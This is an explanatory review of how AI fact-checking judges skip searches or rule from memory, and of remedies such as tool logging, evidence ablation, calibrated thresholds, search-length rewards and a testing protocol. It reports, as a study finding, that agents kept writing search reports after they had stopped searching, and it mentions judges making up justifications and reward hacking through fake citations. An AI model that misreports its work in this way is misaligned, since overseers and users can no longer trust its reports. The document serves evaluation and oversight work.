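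Asking a chatbot the same question every day can show such changes but not explain them. The vendor may have changed the model or its instructions, the search engine may have found a new page, or the correct answer may have changed. The chatbot may also have searched on one day but not another.

Chance alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a chatbot never changes but gives a wrong answer at random 10% of the time. The chance that it is wrong on one day and right on the next is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Ten weeks contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so each question would have about six such reversals on average.

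Asking the question several times within an hour would help to separate these causes, because the web and the product are unlikely to change in that time. According to SciTechDaily, answers changed when researchers asked ChatGPT the same question ten times. The Ostrava judge also changed some of its verdicts when given identical requests. If answers vary much more between days than within an hour, the product or its sources have probably changed.

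### What a fair version comparison would hold fixed

A new version of a judge might give more verdicts without a search than the old one even if it is no more willing to skip checks. The table lists possible explanations.

| Possible cause | Why it could mislead | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Later training data | The new version knows more and needs fewer searches | Use claims that neither version can settle from memory |
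| Search index | One version gets better results than the other | Give both the same saved collection of pages |
| Prompt or harness | One version has different instructions or limits | Send both identical requests and save the raw responses |
| Reasoning setting | "Medium" may mean less reasoning in the new version | Test several settings and record how many tokens each uses |
| Random variation | A single run may be unusual | Repeat each claim, alternating between versions |
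| Fallback model | A different model answers under the same name | Record which model gave each verdict |

In Lenz's study, when Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer, the program used Claude Opus 4.8 instead and recorded the result under Fable 5's name. This affected 142 of the 997 claims (14%). It may not have changed the study's conclusions much, but it would be a serious flaw in a comparison of Claude versions.

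Differences in knowledge are harder to deal with. If the old version can settle 60% of the claims from memory and the new one 70%, and each searches exactly when it should, the share of verdicts given without a search rises from 60% to 70%, which does no harm. The tester should therefore first ask both versions about each claim several times with search switched off. Events after both training cutoffs are a good source of claims that neither version can settle from memory. About half of these claims should be false, and some should contain no date or word such as "recent".

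Both versions should check the same claims, because this gives a more precise comparison. Let b be the share of claims for which only the new version skips the search, c the share for which only the old version does, and n the number of claims. Then

difference = b − c, standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

Suppose two versions of a judge check the same 200 claims, and the old version skips the search on 10% of them and the new one on 15%. Only the new version skips it on 7% of the claims, and only the old one on 2%. The difference is 5 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. If each version had checked a different set of 200 claims, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the interval would include zero. Repeated runs show how often each version changes its own decision to search, and averaging them makes the estimate more precise.

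Vendors often change a model and its prompt at the same time. To separate the two effects, the tester needs to run both models with both prompts. Suppose the old model skips 10% of necessary searches with the old prompt and 18% with the new one, while the new model skips 12% and 20%. The product's rate rises from 10% to 20%, with the prompt accounting for 8 of the 10 points and the model for 2. Outsiders can run this test only if the vendor discloses its prompts and keeps the old model available.

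A controlled test of this kind would not predict exactly what users experience, because users get the vendor's own search tool and default settings. To address this, Phukan and colleagues tested most models both in a shared program and with the vendors' own tools. Doing the same for two versions of a model would show whether the model's own search behavior had changed and whether the product had become more or less likely to skip a search.

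## Tested ways to detect and reduce skipped checks

The most direct way to detect a skipped check is to log what the judge did. The program that runs the tools should write the log, because a model's own account may be false. For example, the agents trained by Sun and colleagues kept writing search reports after they had stopped searching. A useful log includes every query and its results, every page request and whether it succeeded, and the exact text that reached the judge.

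Such a log can prove that no search took place, but not that the judge used the results of a search it ran. A list of opened pages can also mislead, because the model may have read only part of each page. The HalluHard judge built by Fan and colleagues downloads whole pages, but a program then selects at most about 1,500 words for the model to read. Comparing the passages a judge cites with the text it received reveals citations from memory, but not whether the judge ignored a decisive passage it received.

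A judge's searching can also get worse while a study is running. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge with live web search to decide whether citations written by language models were real. Partway through data collection, the judge began failing to confirm works that exist, and so labelled real citations as fabricated. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds, and had a sample judged again to measure the errors. Naboulsi also tested whether the fault had affected some experimental conditions more than others, which could create a false difference between them.

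### Claims known to be false

An evaluator can also mix false claims in among those the judge checks and count how many it accepts. This tests the verdicts, so it works even when no log exists. The difficulty is making sure the claims are false.

Naboulsi's study shows how much work this can take. It includes 300 questions for which no correct citation exists, so any citation a model offers is fabricated. To confirm that a candidate work did not exist, a program searched four databases of papers and court cases for similar titles, then rejected the candidate if its meaning was too close to that of the nearest results. In a trial, this second check rejected all 30 pairs of known near-duplicates, but also 3 of 6 pairs of related but different papers. The check therefore loses some good test items, but that is better than keeping a supposedly nonexistent work that turns out to be real.

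However, test claims about completely invented subjects may be too easy. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that do not exist and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works and guess at the obscure ones. The study tested question answering, but a model judging claims may well behave the same way. Changing one detail of an obscure true fact makes a better test claim. The test should also include the true original, as with the planted faults described earlier.

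A judge can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason. The 14B judge that Mohammadi tested named the wrong fault type for 74 of the 257 planted faults it caught. Some of these labels were defensible, since an agent that stops early and then reports success has also made an unsupported claim. When the judge is a fact-checker, someone should read a sample of its rejections to see whether they mention the altered detail.

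### Removing the evidence

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a judge's verdict depends on the evidence it cites. The judge receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. A program then deletes the cited sentences and asks for a new verdict, and repeats this four times. A judge that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the supporting sentences are gone.

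One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the program removed the sentence supporting it, Llama 3.1 8B kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

The main measure is

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy with all the evidence).

A value of 1 means the judge kept none of its correct verdicts after the first removal. The table shows the FEVER accuracies behind this measure, calculated from the published scores. Low figures in the last two columns are good, because the judge should no longer be able to give the original verdict.

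| Judge | Correct with all the evidence | Same after one removal | Same after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they remember than on the evidence, but the figures don't fully support this. After one sentence of evidence is removed, another may still prove the claim, so a judge could rightly keep its verdict. The results after four removals are a better guide, and by then Gemini and Qwen kept almost none of their verdicts. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, none of the four off-the-shelf models kept more than about 6%. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did keep many verdicts on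 FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia and are probably familiar to them.

The fifth row shows a more worrying failure, which an accuracy test alone would not detect. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and their evidence produced the most accurate judge in the table, but that judge hardly responded when the evidence was removed. The training data contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so the model had no examples of when to abstain.

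The test needs five verdicts per claim and only works for judges that read a fixed set of sentences. If a judge can search, a program would have to block the decisive page from its results, and the judge might then find the same fact elsewhere, which is what it should do. The test also doesn't work for a verdict made without search, because there is no cited passage to remove.

### Replacing the evidence

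Replacing a passage gives a clearer result than removing it, because the evaluator can keep everything else the same. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) does this with small artificial tables. Each table lists five candidates but is missing one relevant entry, and the model must say whether exactly one candidate meets certain conditions. The model is told that missing means unknown, that it must not guess, and that it may make one tool call that would reveal the entry.

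Qwen3-32B, running on a local computer, gave 512 first responses to such tasks. In 33 of them, it named a winner without looking up the missing entry. Bronder restored each of these conversations to the point just after the answer and continued it in three ways. The added tool results were the same length and differed by a single character, a code whose meaning the prompt had explained:

- when the result ruled out the model's answer, it withdrew the answer in all 33 cases;
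- when the result supported the answer, it kept the answer in all 33 cases;
- when the result contained no information, it again kept the answer in all 33 cases.

So the model could use the evidence when it had it, but it failed because it didn't request it. Giving it another turn with no new information had no effect. Developers who hope to fix such verdicts with another turn should make sure that turn adds new evidence.

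The result comes from one model and two closely related kinds of puzzle. The failure also varied by chance. Of the 31 prompts that produced it, 29 did so in only one of two attempts. Gemma 4 31B, given the same tasks in its own prompt format, used the tool all 512 times, so there was no failure to repair.

### Training a judge to depend on its evidence

REAL, the method in the last row of the table above, is Deng and colleagues' remedy. It trains the judge on each claim twice. With all the sentences present, the correct output is the right label and the sentences that prove it. With those sentences removed, the correct output is "not enough information" and no citation. The training loss adds the two parts:

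loss = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(not enough information | claim, sentences without the evidence).

The second part works only if the program removes all the evidence. FEVER's annotators often marked just one of several sentences that prove a claim, so three other models searched for the rest and chose which to add by majority vote.

The effect carried over to subjects outside the training data. On scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, immediate sensitivity rose from 0.48 to 0.92 and accuracy from 83% to 89%. But ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and REAL was less accurate than that on some datasets. On climate claims, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for ordinary fine-tuning.

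That comparison is biased against REAL because the tests left out all claims labelled "not enough information". Every abstention therefore counted as an error, which gave an advantage to judges that never abstained. Leaving out these claims also means the tests don't show whether REAL abstains on the right claims when evidence is naturally thin. The judges in the Ostrava study already abstained on many claims that they had enough evidence to settle, and this kind of training could make that worse.

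### Reading whole pages

HalluHard's judge deals with two other problems, failing to open pages and running a fixed number of searches. It checks cited claims, judging separately whether the cited work exists and whether it contains what the claim attributes to it.

For each claim, a planning model writes a query and receives five results. The program can then download up to two web pages and one PDF. If the planner finds the evidence insufficient, it writes a better query, for at most five rounds. The program splits the downloaded text into blocks and passes the most relevant ones to the judge. If the judge still can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web search.

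Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

| Comparison | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

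HalluHard's judge leads SAFE by about seven claims and OpenAI's web search by about four on whether the source supports the claim. Either lead could be due to chance. The difference in cost is clearer, since the judge cost about a third as much as OpenAI's search and took about as long. It used GPT-5 mini, and the searches for all ten answers cost 11 cents.

In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had not seen enough of the text, which supports having judges read whole pages. The other half came from differences in how literally the judges compared a claim with its source, which more reading would not resolve. HalluHard's judge once rejected a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

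In a second check, of 100 legal claims, a human agreed with 94% of the judge's decisions about whether the authority existed and 86% of those about its content. The most common error about existence was a failed search. In one case, the judge found a real court decision online but rejected the citation because it could not confirm the volume and page number. The judge was following its prompt, under which an authority it can't verify counts as wrong. Separating false claims from unconfirmed ones would require a different instruction.

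These comparisons test the whole system. Fan and colleagues don't report how many rounds the planner used or how often it stopped too soon, so the agreement figures provide little evidence about the sufficiency decision.

### Searching in fixed rounds

A program can take that decision away from the model and still let each search build on the last. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for short answers to factual questions. In each round, the judge writes a query, summarises up to three search results, and notes whether they support the answer, contradict it or leave something unresolved. The judge uses this note to write the next query. After three rounds, it reads the whole record and accepts or rejects the answer.

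SAGE's first search query uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't affect it. In one test, a model had named Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song for the television show *Half & Half*. Judges without search accepted this answer, but SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

On two sets of questions with human labels, SAGE's verdicts agreed with those labels more closely than the same judge's did without search, for every pair of models tested. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.91 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and from 0.38 to 0.70 on HotpotQA. The main judges all dated from 2024 or earlier and stored less knowledge than current models, so they had more to gain from search.

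Searching raised agreement with a reference-based evaluator by 6 to 28 points on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change. On TriviaQA, which covers well-known facts, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. SAGE still ran three searches for every TriviaQA answer. Judging each answer takes ten model calls, three for each of the three rounds and one for the verdict.

Three rounds worked best, and a fourth made results worse by filling the record with repeated or irrelevant material. The generated queries helped more on AmbigQA than on HotpotQA. With GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers, replacing those queries with the original question lowered the F1 score from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA and from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA.

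The researchers read 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 32, the evidence was accurate but the judge's reasoning was flawed. In 23, the judge misinterpreted the question and searched for the wrong thing, and in 15 the search found too little evidence. In another 13, the evidence was unclear, and the judge relied on memory and made up a justification. Fixed rounds prevent verdicts without search, but some verdicts are still premature.

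### Searching only when the judge is unsure

SAGE's three searches on easy trivia are what *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a later system from the same researchers, tries to avoid. Badshah and colleagues first have the judge decide from memory and measure its uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". This uncertainty, called entropy, is close to zero when almost all the probability is on one verdict and highest when it is split evenly. The program then follows three steps:

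1. If the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, it accepts the verdict without a search.
2. Otherwise it runs one search, gives the judge the top three results, and accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is at or below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too unsure, it abstains and leaves the case to a person.

FIRE also searches only when the model is unsure, but it relies on the model to say so. Here, labelled examples determine how sure the judge must be. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α for accepted verdicts and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. If R is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, the thresholds should satisfy

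P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

To check a pair of thresholds, the program counts the m verdicts they accept on the labelled examples and the w errors among them. It then finds the Clopper–Pearson upper bound u, the error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors in m verdicts is δ. The pair passes if u is no greater than the error limit α. With δ and α both at 5%, a pair needs at least 59 accepted verdicts to pass if none are wrong, and at least 93 if one is wrong.

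The guarantee holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In practice, the program tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, which favours pairs that passed by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 possible values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, and a pair with no mistakes among its accepted verdicts would need 328 of them to pass instead of 59.

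The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and later cases come from the same source, and that the labels are right. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced the labels by comparing answers with a reference, so the error rates are relative to its labels.

Four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, assessed two models' answers to four sets of questions. In all 32 combinations, the error rate averaged over 100 random divisions of the data stayed at or below the chosen limit. In one combination, the average was 14% and the limit was 15%. The error rate there typically varied by one or two percentage points between divisions, so it probably exceeded the limit in some of them.

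Searching let the judge decide many more cases. With errors limited to 20%, Qwen3-8B could decide on 7% of its own answers to Natural Questions when it judged from memory alone, and on 82% when it could search. But with a limit of 5%, no judge decided more than 21% of the cases on any of the four sets. A developer who needs that accuracy from such small judges would have to send most cases to people.

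In 14% to 29% of cases, the single search made the judge less certain, and the second threshold then stopped the program from accepting many of those verdicts. The method seems to work despite changes on the web. When the researchers repeated the searches for two sets of questions about three months later, fewer than half of the links were the same, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

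A limit on the overall error rate doesn't prevent one-sided errors. If 90% of claims are true, a judge that accepts everything meets a 10% limit but catches no false claims. In Ding and colleagues' test on PopQA, only 23% of the answers Qwen3-8B gave without a search were right, so a judge could meet a 25% limit by rejecting all of them. Setting separate limits for accepted and rejected claims would solve this problem but require more labels.

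### Rewarding a model for searching long enough

Apart from REAL, the remedies so far leave the model unchanged. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to decide when to search, open a page or stop. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of a 30-billion-parameter research agent checking claims. From the agent's second step on, GPT-5.1 reviews each step before it takes effect. If the agent tries to give a verdict that the evidence doesn't support, GPT-5.1 corrects the reasoning and makes the agent choose again. The training set contains only the 4,361 correct runs with more than three tool calls.

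The second stage is reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that the model did not reliably get right after the first stage. The reward for each attempt is

reward = outcome + ω × tool bonus + format bonus.

The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The tool bonus is at most 0.15, and correct formatting adds 0.05. The factor ω is 0 for any attempt with three or fewer tool calls. Above that, it is 1 for attempts that use at most one more call than the shortest correct attempt, and it halves with every two further calls. The shortest correct attempt must also have more than three calls. If there is none, no attempt gets a bonus.

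Suppose three attempts at the same claim are correct and well formatted, and make two, five and nine calls. With the full bonus available, their rewards are 1.05, 1.20 and about 1.09, so the attempt with five calls scores highest and the one that stopped after two scores lowest. A reward based only on the outcome would be the same for all three.

The bonus requires at least one correct attempt with more than three calls, so it could not restore searching in a model that had stopped altogether, as the one in Sun and colleagues' experiment did. The first-stage examples reduce this risk by starting the model off with long searches. The reward also doesn't encourage quick verdicts on easy claims, so the trained model may well make four calls to confirm that Paris is the capital of France.

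The training also targets skipped checks more directly by ignoring valid tool calls that fail because a website or network is down. Otherwise, these failures could teach the model to avoid using tools.

OpenFC reached an average accuracy of 70.4% on six fact-checking datasets, the highest of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared, and both training stages contributed to this result. The search tool hid professional fact-checking sites and pages published after each claim, so the model could not look up a published verdict. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model gives fewer premature verdicts, because training can also improve how a model writes queries or reads results.

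### Checking whether a verdict has support

Bronder tested a remedy that requires no training and leaves most verdicts alone. After the model answers, a program tries every possible value for the missing table entry. If the correct answer changes with the value, the model needed that entry. The program fetches the entry and lets the model answer again only if the model named a winner without an entry it needed.

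In a test with 64 tasks that each lacked a necessary entry, Qwen3-32B looked up the evidence itself in 41, declined to name a winner in 2, and named a winner without support in 21. Of these 21 answers, 10 were wrong and 11 happened to be right. After the program made 21 extra calls, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones. Accuracy rose from 54 to 64 out of 64.

The 11 lucky answers show why the rule tests whether an answer is supported rather than whether it is correct. The program can check support using only the visible table and the model's reply, but it would need the right answer in advance to intervene only on wrong answers.

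The test probably overstates how often the rule would be needed, because the model gave an unsupported answer in a third of these tasks but in only 5% to 6% of the responses in three later experiments. The test also did not measure unnecessary interventions. It included 32 further tasks with complete information, but in 30 of them the program deliberately supplied the extra evidence to see whether it would change a correct answer, which it never did.

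Real claims don't come with a table that marks the missing entry, so to use the rule in fact-checking, a program would first need a list of the facts each claim requires. For the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, the list would contain the founder's name, her birthplace and the country it is in. The program would then check whether it already has a passage on each fact and search for those it lacks. This version of the rule is untested. A model would have to write the list and match the passages to it, and it could make mistakes in both.

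### What each remedy costs and leaves open

No study seems to have tested these remedies on the same claims, so their accuracy figures can't be compared. Their costs and aims can.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Work for each claim or answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | Unopened pages | One to five rounds of search, with pages downloaded as needed | Early stops, and differences over how literally to read a source |
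| SAGE | Verdicts without search | Three searches and ten model calls | Bad reasoning from good evidence |
| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain | Unjustified confidence | One verdict, plus a search and a second verdict if unsure | Confident errors, and many cases for people if the limit is strict |
| OpenFC | Poor decisions about searching and stopping | Up to 30 tool calls, after costly training | Unnecessary searches on easy claims |
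| REAL | Verdicts from memory | One verdict, after training | Possibly too many abstentions |
| Bronder's rule | Verdicts that lack a necessary fact | One extra call and reply when the rule applies | Finding out which facts a real claim needs |

Requiring a minimum number of searches is simpler than any of these, but it did not raise FIRE's score. Other methods use rules to check a verdict against its cited passages, or warn against misleading notes. These methods deal with evidence the judge already has, and they can remove correct verdicts or useful advice.

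For most developers, the cheapest useful combination is probably a calibrated confidence threshold for skipping the search, followed by a judge that can open whole pages. This would save searches on familiar claims and use them on the rest. It would still miss errors made with high confidence, so it needs regular testing.

### A protocol for testing a judge

This protocol combines the tests above. The numbers are a starting point for a judge that checks a few thousand claims a month. Developers should use larger numbers if the judge's errors would have serious consequences.

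For every verdict, the program should save:

- the model version, prompt, reasoning setting and search provider;
- each query, the results it returned and the time;
- each page request, marked as opened, blocked or failed;
- the exact text the judge received;
- the judge's original reply, and the final label if a rule changed it.

A program can use these records to calculate the share of verdicts reached without a search, the share based only on snippets, and the share that cite text the judge never received. Somebody should also check a few logs against the raw responses by hand to catch errors like the faulty search count for Gemini.

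The developer should keep at least 400 human-labelled claims, 200 true and 200 false. If the judge correctly rejects 90% of the false ones, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about four points. With the error rates from the earlier example of a system that is 80% accurate, 200 labels of each kind would cut the standard error of the corrected score from 2.7 points to 2.2. A developer who compares several systems needs labelled claims from each.

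About half the claims should concern recent or obscure facts that the judge can't settle from memory, and some of these should have no time cue. Most false claims should be altered versions of true ones in the same set. Two people should label every claim independently. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed around ten hours to label about 120 claims from research papers, so 400 such claims would take each person about 33 hours, though everyday claims should go faster.

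A developer who sets a threshold for when a judge can skip searches needs a second labelled set to measure the judge's errors. Measuring them on the claims used to choose the threshold would make the judge look too accurate. To meet a 10% error limit, at most 12 of 200 accepted verdicts can be wrong, even if the developer tests only one threshold chosen in advance.

For about 50 of the accepted claims, the program should also create three altered versions of the evidence. The first removes the decisive passage, the second replaces it with one that contradicts the claim, and the third replaces it with an irrelevant one of similar length. The judge should change its verdict for each version unless other evidence still supports the claim. The program should run the judge three times on each version because its verdicts can vary between runs.

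The full test should be repeated whenever the vendor or developer changes the model, prompt, reasoning setting, search provider or surrounding program. Until the new test is finished, the old error rates should not be used to correct new scores. If there is no known change, repeating the test every three months seems reasonable, because the thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* held up well over that period.

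A weekly run of 50 fixed claims, half of them false, can reveal sudden problems in between. If a judge that normally rejects 90% of false claims started accepting half of all claims unchecked, it would reject about 11 of the 25 false ones instead of 22 or 23. A fall from 90% to 80% would mean only two or three fewer rejections, too few to distinguish from chance.

A person should decide the following claims:

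- those on which the judge abstains after searching;
- those with credible evidence on both sides;
- those whose decisive page was blocked or failed to load;
- those where the verdict cites text that the judge never received;
- those where a wrong verdict could cause serious harm, whatever the judge's confidence.

These categories leave out confident verdicts that the judge reaches on ordinary claims without searching, where a skipped check is hardest to notice. People should also review a random sample of these verdicts each month, without seeing what the judge decided. If they review 59 and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that month's verdicts of this kind were wrong. If they find several mistakes, the judge should search whenever it checks that kind of claim until a new test supports skipping the search.
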